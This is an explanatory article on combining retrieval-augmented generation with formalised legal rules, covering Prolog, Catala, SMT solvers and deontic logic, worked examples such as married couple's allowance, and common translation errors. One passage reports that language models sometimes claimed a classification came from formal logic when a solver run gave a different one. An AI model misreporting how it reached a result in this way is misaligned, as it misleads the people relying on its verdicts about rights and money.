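# Retrieval-augmented generation over formalised rules: how regulations become axioms and where the conversion fails

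## What a formalised rule base is and how a language model uses it

A formalised rule base is a collection of regulations, guidelines or policies rewritten in a formal language so that a program can work out what they imply for a particular case. Each rewritten rule or definition is an axiom, a statement that the program takes as given. Large language models now translate written rules into axioms and turn a person's question and circumstances into facts to which the axioms can apply. Either the model or a separate logic program then draws the conclusion. People build these systems for questions where a wrong answer deprives someone of money or a right, such as those about tax reliefs, immigration status, insurance claims and criminal sentences.

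### One rule, worked by hand

Gann and Gertz (2026), in *NeSy-RAG*, use a small rule of British tax relief as a sample. A person who does not claim one relief, marriage allowance, may be able to claim another, married couple's allowance, if that person or their partner was born before 6 April 1935. In predicate logic the rule looks like this:

∀x ( ¬Claims(x) ∧ Born(x) → Eligible(x) )

The symbols mean "for every x, if not Claims(x) and Born(x), then Eligible(x)". Claims, Born and Eligible are predicates, which are named properties that are true or false of a case. Born(x) is shorthand for "x or x's partner was born before 6 April 1935".

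Suppose we have two facts about a woman called Ann, ¬Claims(ann) and Born(ann). The axiom applies to everyone, so Ann is eligible if she does not claim marriage allowance and meets the date condition. Both conditions are true, so Eligible(ann) follows. This is the verdict, the system's final output on the case.

Even this axiom differs slightly from its source sentence, because it turns "may be able to claim" into definite eligibility. The sentence also gives a condition for claiming but none for refusal, so if Ann did claim marriage allowance, the axiom would yield no conclusion about her. The code that Gann and Gertz's system generated from the same sentence contains a second rule, which refuses anyone who fails either condition, because they prompted the language model to add the negated version of every rule. A tax adviser would very likely read the sentence that way too, but the second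 rule is still an interpretation, and the code doesn't mark it as one.

### How a solver reaches a verdict

A solver is a program that carries out such derivations. Two kinds are common in this field. Prolog, a programming language built on logic, works backwards from the question. To show that Ann is eligible, it looks for a rule whose conclusion is eligibility, then tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in turn from other rules, stored facts or the user's answers. If every attempt fails, Prolog treats the claim as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

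An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. It has arithmetic and similar theories built in, so it can handle ages, dates and sums of money. It returns SAT, for satisfiable, if some assignment of values makes every formula true, and UNSAT if none does. Z3, which comes up again below, is an SMT solver.

UNSAT is the more useful answer because it gives a test of whether a conclusion follows. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) set out this test for contracts in *Know Your Limits*. Let P stand for everything given and H for the hypothesis. P entails H when "P and not H" is unsatisfiable, meaning that there is no possible situation in which P is true and H is false. For Ann, P is the axiom plus the two facts, and H is Eligible(ann). Adding ¬Eligible(ann) to P creates a contradiction, since the axiom and the facts already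 imply Eligible(ann). The solver therefore returns UNSAT, which confirms that P entails H.

A second run checks "P and H". If this is unsatisfiable, P contradicts H. If both runs return SAT, P neither entails nor contradicts H, which Wang and colleagues label "neutral". Without the fact about dates of birth, Ann's case becomes neutral, because she is eligible in one consistent situation and ineligible in another.

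The test is stricter than ordinary reading. In one example, a clause lets a recipient use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The correct label for the claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement is neutral, because the clause doesn't establish that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would immediately agree that the claim follows from the clause.

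A lone SAT proves much less than a lone UNSAT. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, apply Z3 to Chinese criminal law, and one of their cases concerns a man who sold two grams of methamphetamine and six tablets of another drug. Their program tries the sentencing rules for trafficking from the harshest downwards. The rules for large quantities, for medium quantities and for small quantities with serious circumstances all come back UNSAT. The rule for a small quantity without such circumstances comes back SAT, which fixes a range of up to three years. (A language model then chose two years within that range. The court had imposed one year and two months.)

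The procedure works because the facts include the quantity. SAT means only that the facts do not rule a condition out, so if the quantity were missing, a bare check could stop at the harshest rule. Chen and colleagues give every field a default value, which presumably prevents this, but the check then relies on an assumed value instead of a fact.

A solver therefore guarantees only that the verdict follows from the axioms and the facts. No solver can establish from the axioms alone whether they are faithful, meaning that they give the same results as the source text in every case the text decides.

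### Retrieval, and four ways to combine it with formal rules

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to have a language model answer from a large body of text. A program first splits the documents into chunks, typically about a paragraph each. An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The program converts each question the same way, finds the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's, and pastes those chunks into the language model's prompt for it to answer from. The method is weak in law because similarity in meaning is a poor guide to legal relevance. An exception forty pages from the rule it modifies may share hardly any words with the question it decides.

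Adding formal rules leaves a designer with two decisions: when to translate the text, and whether to search at all. They give four designs.

| Design | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve text and reason in words | All translation; vague wording causes no special trouble | Reasoning that no program can check; overlooked exceptions |
| Retrieve text and formalise it on the spot | Translating passages nobody asks about; the wording is always current | A fresh chance of mistranslation with every question, and no time for human review |
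| Formalise in advance and retrieve axioms | Repeated translation; experts can review the axioms once | A search that misses a needed exception or definition |
| Formalise in advance and load the whole rule base | The search; identical facts always get identical verdicts | Silence beyond what someone has encoded; one bad axiom spoils every case it touches |

In *NeuroSymbolic AI for Legal AI-TRISM*, Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2026) show how a model can go wrong when it reasons in words. A contract clause required Party A to cover third-party claims against Party B, except claims arising from B's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In July 2025 they asked GPT-4 and SaulLM, a model trained on legal text, whether A must cover all third-party claims. Both answered yes, although the exception was in the same sentence as the duty. A test of two old models on one clause is weak evidence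 about the systems of late 2026, which would probably answer correctly. Even with newer systems, though, an answer in prose contains nothing that a program can verify.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) formalises financial regulations *on the spot*. A language model picks out the provisions mentioned in a case, a search by keyword and by embedding adds related ones, and the model then rewrites them as constraints for an SMT solver. Gann and Gertz's system also starts by formalising what it retrieves, writing a small Prolog module for each chunk, but it can keep the modules for later questions and so moves closer to the third design with use.

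They tested it on ShARC, a set of questions about rules from the British government's website. It answered 61.1% correctly, against 42.8% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with the same language model. However, the same model without any Prolog reached 64.1% when it received the right passage and all the user's details at the start. The test also did not involve a real search, because the experimenters mixed the relevant passage with two random ones. The formal code helped most in detecting that a needed fact was missing, which is a real advantage but a more specific one than better legal reasoning. It identified 61% of the questions that could not yet be answered, against 19% for the ordinary system.

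Chen and colleagues follow the third design. They compile the articles of the criminal code beforehand into a searchable store of formal rules. For each case, two language models, one instructed to argue for the prosecution and one for the defence, propose applicable articles using an embedding search. Z3 then checks whether the facts meet the conditions of those articles.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a recent commercial example of the fourth design in *Confidently Wrong*, a paper from Aethis, a company that makes eligibility software. Language models write the rules once, and an SMT-based engine decides every case from then on. The paper's best argument for this design is stability. When Simpson and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same insurance questions with the same prompt in March and April 2026, its accuracy rose from 96.6% to 100% with no change in the model's version name.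 An insurer that had approved the March behaviour would have had no notice of the change. The Aethis engine agreed with the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 test scenarios, but a solver running those rules would almost inevitably agree with them, so the score is no evidence that the rules match their sources. Simpson and colleagues are fairly open about this and say that the uncertainty has moved to the writing of the rules, where people can inspect it.

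### From the British Nationality Act to language models

Loading the whole rule base is also the oldest of the four designs. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog rules without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes the resulting program of about 500 rules. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the birth, either parent is a citizen or settled in the country. The Prolog version follows this wording closely: x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK, on a date y, y is not before commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y. In a sample session, the program collects details of a boy called Peter and his father William, concludes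 that Peter is a citizen, and on request displays the rules it used.

The first formalisation of section 1(1) had to be revised to fit the rest of the Act. Section 1(3) applies only to people who have not become citizens under the earlier subsections, so the rules had to record the date and the section by which each person acquired citizenship. A later section allows a child to become legitimate when the parents marry, which can change who legally counts as the father, so "parent of" had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that used it. "The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" compares the finished rules to an axiomatic theory in mathematics, where theorems can have rigorous proofs but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Justifying the axioms is still the central difficulty forty years later.

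The program handled vague terms such as "good character" in the simplest way: it could assume that the term applied and add it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." An assessment by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, objects that only courts and tribunals can interpret such terms with authority, and that a user's interpretation may differ from theirs. It adds that the program contains no case law. Sergot and colleagues had acknowledged this. They aimed to apply rules mechanically and did not address legal reasoning in general.

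Governments took up the idea under the name "rules as code", coined by a New Zealand team called Better Rules. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper, define it as creating an official machine-readable version of a rule alongside the ordinary text. At present each agency, bank and software firm makes its own translation, and the translations can drift from the policy and from one another. In 2020 Mohun and Roberts knew of no large-scale use embedded across governments. Lindqvist (2026), in *Rules as Code in practice*, reports that the Dutch tax administration processes more than 50 million decisions a year with rule-based systems, and dates Dutch use of the method to 2008. The two reports can both be true because a tax office's internal rules engine is not an official machine-readable version of the law.

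Elsewhere, the movement is still developing tools and working practices. Denmark checks whether agencies can implement each new law digitally. GovCMS, the Australian government's web platform, offers modules that connect agency sites to OpenFisca, an open-source rules engine. Digital Government's *Presentation of Rules as Code action plan* (2026) summarises a European action plan that calls for shared standards and joint experiments.

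Diver criticises the movement in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. He argues that a legal rule works only when someone interprets it for the circumstances at hand, and that self-executing code runs before anyone can do so. He worries more when the code has more authority, so software that helps drafters test a bill concerns him far less than code that a legislature enacts as law.

For decades the practical obstacle was labour. Sadri's pace was roughly a page per working day. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) gives largely anecdotal figures of four or five pages a day for experienced coders today, and also mentions burnout. Earlier software for parsing legal text helped only to a limited extent. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites work on tax law in which the language was too complex for the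 parsers. Language models made autoformalisation, the automatic translation of text into a formal language, look feasible for ordinary regulations. *DeonticBench* (2026) describes the now common two-step method, in which a model writes a symbolic program and an external solver executes it. Horner and colleagues used models to translate Australian rules on how telephone companies handle complaints into a logic designed for duties and exceptions, and found promising agreement with expert versions.

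### Where a verdict can go wrong

Ann's case can show what can fail between a written rule and a verdict. The problem may be in the text, before any software processes it. The sentence about married couple's allowance does not settle whether a husband who has moved out still counts as a partner, so even a better translator could not get the answer from it.

Suppose that in the next step, translation, the language model renders "you or your partner" as "you and your partner". Ann then loses the allowance because her husband is younger than she is. This is a silent error, since the code runs without a warning. A check against the source should catch it, but tests would miss it if the partners in every test couple were the same age.

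If the system searches its rule base, it may fetch this axiom and miss another that defeats it. The model can also get the facts wrong. Ann writes that her late husband was born in 1934, and the model has to decide whether he is still her partner for this purpose. The last step, applying the axioms, can fail too. Wang and colleagues found that language models sometimes reported a classification as if they had worked through the formal logic, but a solver run on the same formulas gave a different one. In Gann and Gertz's test, 2.2% of runs crashed because the Prolog was malformed. A crash is the easiest of these failures to handle, because the system can abstain, returning no verdict, and pass Ann's case to a person.

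## Turning a provision into axioms

Converting a regulation into axioms takes six steps: splitting the text, fixing a vocabulary of predicates, working out what each passage does, writing the axioms, linking them to their sources and merging duplicates. Published systems combine some of these steps and skip others. Horner and colleagues translated the Australian code on telephone complaints, which has a clause that illustrates most of the difficulties. Under that clause, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three later clauses, (c), (d) or (e).

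### Splitting the text

The first step is to split the regulation into passages short enough to translate one at a time, each with its clause number. Some articles of the telecommunications code run to four or five pages, and a model given that much text at once tends to overlook details. Horner and colleagues therefore had one model, DeepSeek-R1, split the code before translation. If a list had more than two items, each item became its own passage.

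Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, tried extracting rules from AI policy documents using three sizes of passage. Single sentences produced few duplicate rules, but the rules lacked qualifiers found in neighbouring sentences. With overlapping windows of several sentences, the model restated similar rules. Whole paragraphs worked best. The pipeline can also filter the text before extraction, favouring sentences with duty words, exception phrases or deadlines and giving definitions less weight. This saves money but misses duties phrased without the usual words. Giving definitions less weight also looks risky, since a rule often depends on one.

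No choice of passage size helps when an exception is far from its rule. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), which introduces a programming language for statutes, works through section 121 of the US tax code. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit on a home from income tax if the seller owned it and lived in it for two of the past five years. Paragraph (b) caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and later withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it in the previous two years. A translator who saw only paragraph (a) would write an axiom with no cap, which would misstate the law even though it translated the paragraph correctly.

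### Fixing a vocabulary

This step turns the passages into a list of predicates with agreed meanings. Catala makes it compulsory, because the programmer must declare every person, date and amount before writing any rule. Writing the declarations for section 121 requires two decisions that a reader of the English might never notice. The program keeps separate lists for periods of ownership and residence, because they need not overlap. "Two years" becomes 730 days, because a tax regulation counts a year as 365 days and Catala deliberately has no built-in year.

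Language models that translate a text passage by passage are poor at keeping predicate names consistent. The expert version of the telecommunications code used the predicate `resolvable15Days` throughout. The models that Horner and colleagues tested wrote `resolveIn15Days` in one place, `resolvedBy15Days` in another and `cannotResolveIn15Days` in a third. A solver treats these as unrelated, so a fact recorded under one name triggers no rule that uses another. In the clause on closing complaints, the models introduced a predicate meaning "has complied with clause (c)", but their translation of clause (c) never used it, so a company that had complied could never rely on that compliance as a ground for closing a complaint.

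Horner and colleagues tried three remedies. When they gave the models a list of all earlier predicates, the models reused more of them, often where they did not belong. When they supplied every passage at once, reuse rose slightly, but the models merged facts that should have stayed separate. Having one model extract the predicates and another write the rules gave worse results than a single prompt. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well name predicates consistently across a whole code. A program can also find some of these faults without a model by listing every predicate used as a condition that no rule concludes and no user supplies.

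People also have trouble with vocabulary. Horner and colleagues recount an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. Working alone, they agreed in meaning on about half of the terms and 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common list of terms, agreement on the rules rose to between 26% and 53%. They still disagreed about roughly half of the rules or more, so a score for "agreement with the expert version" partly measures agreement with one expert's habits.

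Another reason to settle the vocabulary early comes from ordinary programming. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* cites evidence that telling a model the name, inputs and output of the function it must write improves the result more than other additions to the prompt.

### Sorting conditions, exceptions, duties and definitions

The conversion takes the passages and the vocabulary and produces a record that separates whom a rule binds, when it applies, what defeats it and what it requires. Datla and colleagues use a form with fixed fields for the actor, the kind of data, conditions, exceptions, the requirement and the evidence that would show compliance. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes using Python code in a similar way, which keeps the hierarchy of the legal text and the dependencies between its rules.

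The record for the complaints clause should contain one prohibition and four exceptions. In one output that Horner and colleagues discuss, the model wrote four permissions to close a complaint, one for consent and one for each later clause, but no prohibition. A company could therefore close every complaint on arrival without breaking any of these rules.

Experts can make this mistake too. One of the three worked examples in the same researchers' prompt concerns a ban on disclosing personal information, except with the consumer's consent or as required to manage a complaint with the industry ombudsman. The example turns the ombudsman exception into an *obligation* to disclose whenever the ombudsman asks. The clause only lifts the ban, though another part of the law may impose such a duty. The researchers gave the models this example as a pattern to copy.

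In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), Zin, Wehnert and colleagues translated Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 6 lists the lawful grounds for processing personal data. They gave a customised ChatGPT-5 one prompt with five stages. The first two collect the relevant recitals (the explanatory preamble) and the articles that Article 6 depends on. The third combines them into one detailed rule, the fourth rewrites it in if-then form and the fifth produces a Prolog program. Lawyers then reviewed the if-then rules, and specialists reviewed the code.

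One of the lawyers' objections concerned consent. A company may make its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need. This counts against the consent being free, but a judge has to weigh it alongside other considerations, and its weight depends on the case. In the model's version, such consent is never free, which turns a factor into a condition that settles the matter. An ordinary if-then rule cannot represent a factor, so whoever writes the rule has to distort the factor or leave the question to a person.

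*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake with the right to data portability, which lets people obtain their data in a machine-readable format. The system made "identity verified" a condition for the data to count as the requester's own. Under that rule, a requester whose identity the company had not finished checking had no right at all. Legally, the requester has the right throughout, and the check only affects when the company can safely hand over the data.

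### One rule in several languages

This step converts the sorted records into axioms. An axiom's form depends on the target language, and the languages differ most in how they treat exceptions. For example, under a simplified version of the complaints clause, a company must not close a complaint unless the customer consents. In Prolog this is one line.

```
forbidden_to_close(X) :- complaint(X), \+ consented(X).
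```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `\+` means "cannot be proved". The `\+` operator expresses negation as failure, which applies the closed-world assumption within a rule. But Prolog programmers use `\+` both for an exception that somebody has to establish and for a plain negative condition, and the code doesn't show which they meant.

PROLEG, an extension of Prolog that Japanese researchers built for civil law, puts the exception in a statement of its own.

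```
forbidden_to_close(X) <= complaint(X).
exception(forbidden_to_close(X), consented(X)).
```

Nguyen and colleagues explain that this separation reflects how the burden of proof shifts in court. The customer has to show that there was a complaint, and the company has to show that the customer consented. Their system writes rules in Pythen, a Python format with the same division into conditions and exceptions, but the language model did not always follow that division. It required eight separate negative facts, such as "no medicine basis" and "no public health basis", to conclude that no ground for processing sensitive data applied. Lawyers would assume that each ground is absent until someone establishes it. The verdict was still correct because another part of the system had supplied all eight negative facts.

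Horner and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic, in which `[O]` marks an obligation, `[P]` a permission and `[F]` a prohibition. A minus sign means "not".

```
r1: complaint(X) => [O] -close(X)
r2: complaint(X), consented(X) => [P] close(X)
r2 > r1
```

"Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a conclusion. A conclusion holds if a rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. If the customer has consented, both rules apply, and the third line settles the conflict in favour of `r2`. Without that line, neither conclusion would hold. Horner and colleagues left such rankings out of their experiments because few provisions in their data needed them, but the clause on closing complaints seems to need one.

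An SMT solver needs classical logic, usually in a many-sorted form, where every variable has a declared type such as complaint, person or date.

∀x : Complaint ( ForbiddenToClose(x) ↔ ¬Consented(x) )

The double arrow means "if and only if". Classical logic has no defaults, so the exception must go inside the rule, and each new exception means rewriting that rule. If a translator instead wrote one axiom forbidding the closure of any complaint and another saying that closure is not forbidden once the customer consents, a complaint with consent would make the axioms contradict each other. The solver would then return UNSAT whatever conclusion it was testing, so every conclusion would seem to follow.

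Duties need similar care in classical logic. Translating the ban as "if the customer has not consented, the complaint is not closed" means that nobody ever breaks it, so when a company does, the facts contradict the axiom. A separate predicate such as ForbiddenToClose avoids this by keeping what the law forbids apart from what happened. Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a conclusion only with a complete proof, works much like SMT logic on both points.

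Catala treats the general rule as a default and marks each exception with a keyword. It suits calculations best. The cap in section 121, slightly simplified here, is an example of this structure.

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Internally, each definition becomes a term of the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where the e's are exceptions, c is the condition of the general rule and v is its value. The program evaluates the exceptions first. If exactly one of them gives a value, that value is the result. If two or more do, the program stops with an error. If none does, the result is v when c is true, and otherwise there is no value. A couple who meet the conditions of paragraph (A) and make a profit of $400,000 therefore have a cap of $500,000 and owe no income tax on the profit. Without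 the word `exception`, both definitions would apply to them, and the program would stop. Prolog would return both caps, one after the other.

| Language | Where the exception goes | If the file is silent about consent | If two rules clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog | Inside the rule, as "cannot be proved" | Closing is forbidden | Both answers come out |
| PROLEG | In a separate statement | Closing is forbidden | An exception defeats its rule |
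| Defeasible deontic logic | In a competing rule that ranks higher | Closing is forbidden | Neither conclusion stands without a ranking |
| Catala | In a definition marked `exception` | A condition counts as false; a missing amount or date stops the program | The program stops |
| Classical logic (SMT, Lean) | Inside the rule, as a negative condition | No conclusion either way | Every conclusion follows |

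Catala stops when rules clash, which is probably the safest response for a benefits office because an official finds out that something is wrong. Merigoux and colleagues treat an unresolved clash as a sign of a programming mistake or a flaw in the law. While translating the French family benefits rules into Catala, they also found a bug in the government's official software.

Models write Prolog far better than the specialised languages, so Zin and colleagues asked for Prolog and then converted it to PROLEG. But a few examples can greatly improve a model's output in a specialised language. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to translate French tax and benefit provisions into Catala. The share of its output that was grammatical Catala rose from 2% with no examples to 89% with sixteen examples of similar provisions.

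### Linking and merging

The linking step gives each axiom a pointer to the words it came from. Datla and colleagues store the document, the citation and an identifier for the exact passage. Horner and colleagues put the clause number in the name of each rule. Catala programmers copy the statute into the program and write the code for each paragraph beneath it, so a lawyer can read the two together.

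Links are most useful when one axiom corresponds to one provision. The lawyers who worked with Zin and colleagues preferred this arrangement and objected when the model departed from it. In the rule for processing that is necessary for a contract, the model added a condition that the processing comply with the general principles in Article 5. Those principles apply to all processing, but the model did not add them to every rule. If the legislature amended Article 5, a maintainer would have to find the rules that repeated it.

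The last step merges repeated rules into a shorter list in which each rule keeps links to all its sources. Datla and colleagues first merge rules whose fields are identical, then use embeddings to find rules with nearly the same meaning. They obtained 21 candidate passages and 63 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, and merging reduced the 63 rules to 51.

Their own example shows the danger, because the pipeline merged two different duties into a single obligation. The first requires providers of AI systems to verify and document that other data would not suffice for detecting bias. The second requires them to state in their records of processing activities why they needed sensitive data and why alternatives would not work. A provider could do the check properly and write it up in a test report but leave the reasons out of those records, meeting the first duty and breaching the second.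 The duties overlap heavily, but a cautious reviewer would keep them separate.

### What the pipelines achieved

Horner and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison with an expert translation. They tested models on 22 passages, for which experts had written 52 rules. GPT-4o, after extra training on 44 other passages from the code, had the best balance of precision (the share of its rules that matched an expert rule) and recall (the share of expert rules it found). It wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion, giving a precision of 80% and a recall of 69%. OpenAI's o3, working from the prompt alone, also matched 36 but wrote 57 rules. Every model labelled duties, permissions and prohibitions correctly, so the differences were mainly in the conditions and in what the models left out.

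These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy. The code requires companies to explain their internal priorities both to customers who dislike the timeframes and to customers who ask for urgent treatment. The expert version omitted the second group, so when some models included it, the scoring counted their extra rules as errors. However, older extraction software with no language model had already matched 67% of the expert rules for the same sections, although the researchers behind it counted only 36 rules in the expert version.

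Lorenzo and colleagues had more data, with 416 provisions for training and 89 for testing. Their best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, wrote grammatical Catala 93% of the time, but people had supplied the vocabulary for every provision, which removed one of the hardest steps. Nobody ran the code on test cases. The remaining scores measure how closely the output resembles the reference translation, so a correct translation can lose marks and a wrong one can score well. One output lost marks for saying "up to and including 30 April" where the reference said "before 1 May", which means the same thing. Another applied an amount until the end of December 2023 when the reference stopped at the start of October. The two texts are almost identical, but anyone whose claim fell in those three months would get a different result. Lorenzo and colleagues recommend using the output as a draft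 for lawyers and programmers, which seems right.

Datla and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that their rules "closely match strong human baselines". The pipeline found rules in 55% of the EU AI Act passages where human annotators had found them, and in 71% to 76% of such passages in the three other documents compared. When the researchers compared the contents of the fields, the average similarity was between 0.24 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in wording may explain some of that low score, because a language model judged the similarity of most fields. The pipeline is therefore better at finding rules than at filling in their fields.

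A separate test had a second model criticise each rule and a third repair it. With GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of passages covered from 93% to 94%, but merging then lowered it to 89%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, criticism and repair reduced coverage from 89% to 80%. Processing the AI Act articles cost about $3.50, whereas an experienced annotator would need an estimated four to seven hours.

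Neither of the two GDPR projects reports a success rate. Zin and colleagues meant theirs as a proof of concept and collected examples of what went wrong. They also found that repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes retrieved different sets of related articles. Nguyen and colleagues built a larger system in which one AI agent drafts a scenario, a rule and the relevant facts, and four others score the scenario, the format, the logic and the law. A draft passes if its average score exceeds 70 out of 100. After 400 drafts had passed, human reviewers picked 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, but the number in each group wasn't published. Some of the bad cases were well-formed and consistent but legally wrong. Averaging the scores makes this more likely, because a draft with full marks for scenario, format and logic passes even if its legal score is zero.

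### The married couple's allowance, from snippet to statute

Gann and Gertz printed the complete Prolog module their system wrote for the sentence about married couple's allowance, so anyone can check it against the law. Its central rule is as follows, with the predicate names shortened to the ones used for Ann.

```
eligible :- claims(false), born(true).
```

Under a second rule, a person could claim the allowance if they are eligible. The module omits the words "may be able to", which signal in the original sentence that other conditions exist, and treats the two stated conditions as sufficient.

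The module's two conditions are not enough in law. According to the British government's page *Married Couple's Allowance*, the claimant must meet the birth-date condition, be married or in a civil partnership, and live with the spouse or civil partner. The snippet mentions neither marriage nor living together. A widower born in 1933 who doesn't claim marriage allowance satisfies both conditions in the module, so the program would wrongly find him eligible. It would do the same for an unmarried couple. The page also states, as the snippet does not, that a husband who has moved out still counts if the couple cannot live together because of, for example, illness, work, military service, prison or education.

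The benchmark could not reveal any of this. Its answers depend only on the snippet, so the expected answer to "Could I claim married couple's allowance?" was yes, and the system scored a point.

The module's added rule of refusal is the part that agrees with the law, even though it has the weaker basis in the snippet. The official page *Marriage Allowance* confirms that nobody can receive both allowances at once, and the birth date is a real requirement. A careful translator with only the snippet would have kept the refusal and returned "undetermined, other conditions apply" for everyone else.

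The vocabulary is also flawed, because the predicate `born_before_6_april_1935` covers the user or a partner, which is clear only from a comment in the code. Gann and Gertz show the resulting question to the user as "Born before 06.04.1935?" A woman born in 1940 whose husband was born in 1934 would naturally answer no, and the program would find her ineligible.

With the two official pages as the source, the axiom would look more like this:

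∀x ( Married(x) ∧ (LivesWithSpouse(x) ∨ ApartForListedReason(x)) ∧ Born(x) ∧ ¬Claims(x) → Eligible(x) )

Here Married includes civil partnerships. The axiom handles the widower and the unmarried couple correctly, but it still makes too many people eligible, because the guidance is a summary. Under section 46 of the Income Tax Act 2007, which covers marriages and civil partnerships from 5 December 2005 onwards, the person must also make a claim, meet a residence requirement and have the higher net income in the couple. (If their incomes are equal, the couple choose.) LITRG's *Married couple's allowance*, a guide from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, adds that each couple can claim only one allowance, whereas under the axiom both spouses would be eligible.

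For earlier marriages, Part 3 of the Act gives the tax reduction to the husband, unless the couple have opted for the newer rules. If Ann married in 1960 and the couple never opted for those rules, her husband is entitled to the reduction. Under both the published module and the longer axiom, it would go to Ann instead.

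## Errors made in translation

Gann and Gertz's module for married couple's allowance does not check whether the claimant is married, yet it runs without a warning. Leaving out a condition is one of about ten mistakes that recur when people or language models translate rules. The table illustrates them with an invented council grant towards heating bills. The verdicts assume a program that refuses whatever it cannot prove.

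| Error | Text | Wrong axiom | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Tenants aged 66 or over qualify. | aged66(x) → grant(x) | A homeowner of 70 gets the grant. |
| Invented axiom | (Nothing about savings) | savings(x) > 10,000 → ¬grant(x) | A tenant with £12,000 in the bank gets nothing. |
| Wrong negation | Tenants qualify if they do not receive both pension credit and housing benefit. | ¬pensionCredit(x) ∧ ¬housingBenefit(x) → grant(x) | A tenant who receives only housing benefit gets nothing. |
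| Wrong quantifier | A household qualifies if all its adults are 66 or over. | ∃y ( adultIn(y, h) ∧ aged66(y) ) → grant(h) | A pensioner living with two working sons gets the grant. |
| "Only if" read as "if" | A home qualifies only if its energy rating is E or worse. | ratedEOrWorse(x) → grant(x) | Every draughty house gets the grant, whoever lives there. |
| Lost time limit | Tenants qualify if they claim within 30 days of the bill. | claimed(x) → grant(x) | A claim made a year later succeeds. |
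| Duty turned into fact | Landlords must repair broken boilers. | brokenBoiler(x) → repaired(x) | A tenant without heat gets no emergency payment, because the boiler counts as repaired. |
| Missing priority | Students do not qualify, but disabled students do. | student(x) → ¬grant(x); disabled(x) → grant(x) | A disabled student gets both a yes and a no. |
| Two names for one concept | Tenants qualify. Lodgers count as tenants. | tenant(x) → grant(x); lodger(x) → renter(x) | A lodger gets nothing. |
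| Check that is always true | Income must be below £15,000. | income(x) < 15,000 ∨ income(x) ≥ 0 | Every applicant passes. |

The mistake about the two benefits is also one of scope. The axiom applies "not" to each benefit separately, when it should apply to the pair.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, identify four types of error in translating short logic problems: mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. Their list includes reversed conditionals, swapped quantifiers, missing premises and invented ones. It does not cover deadlines, duties or priorities between rules, which cause much of the difficulty in translating legal texts.

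### What a compiler or solver catches

A compiler or solver detects only mistakes that break the rules of the formal language or lead to a contradiction. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026), GPT-4 wrote a driving rule that called `ValidLicenseQ`, a function that does not exist, so the code could not run as written. Llama, one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested on contracts, often mixed two notations for the solver in one program, or used text strings where the solver requires types. These errors waste time but rarely mislead anyone.

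A program can run without error despite any of the ten mistakes in the table. The two rules about students contradict each other only when a disabled student applies, at which point Catala would halt and an SMT solver could report the conflict. Treating a duty as a fact causes a contradiction only if somebody also records that the boiler has not been repaired. Catala rejects undeclared names, so it would catch a misspelling of `tenant`, but it would accept both `tenant` and `renter` if the translator had declared both. The other seven mistakes produce no error in any case.

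If the program wrongly refuses someone, an appeal may still expose the error, though many people don't appeal. People who get a grant by mistake seldom report it, so errors in the applicant's favour can last for years.

### Which mistakes people make

The largest body of evidence on translation errors comes from students. In *An Empirical Study of Errors in Translating Natural Language into Logic*, Barker-Plummer, Cox and colleagues (2008) studied an exercise in which students translate twenty English sentences about blocks into formulas. They identified 45 error types in 296 wrong answers to one sentence. They then wrote a program that sorted about 85% of 148,681 wrong translations, made by nearly 12,000 students, into those types.

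This list is based on a smaller study than Kim and colleagues report. They extended the list to language models and attribute it to an analysis of 604,000 student errors, but that figure comes from a larger collection that Barker-Plummer, Cox and Dale released later. The larger collection contains more than 4.5 million translations by 55,000 students.

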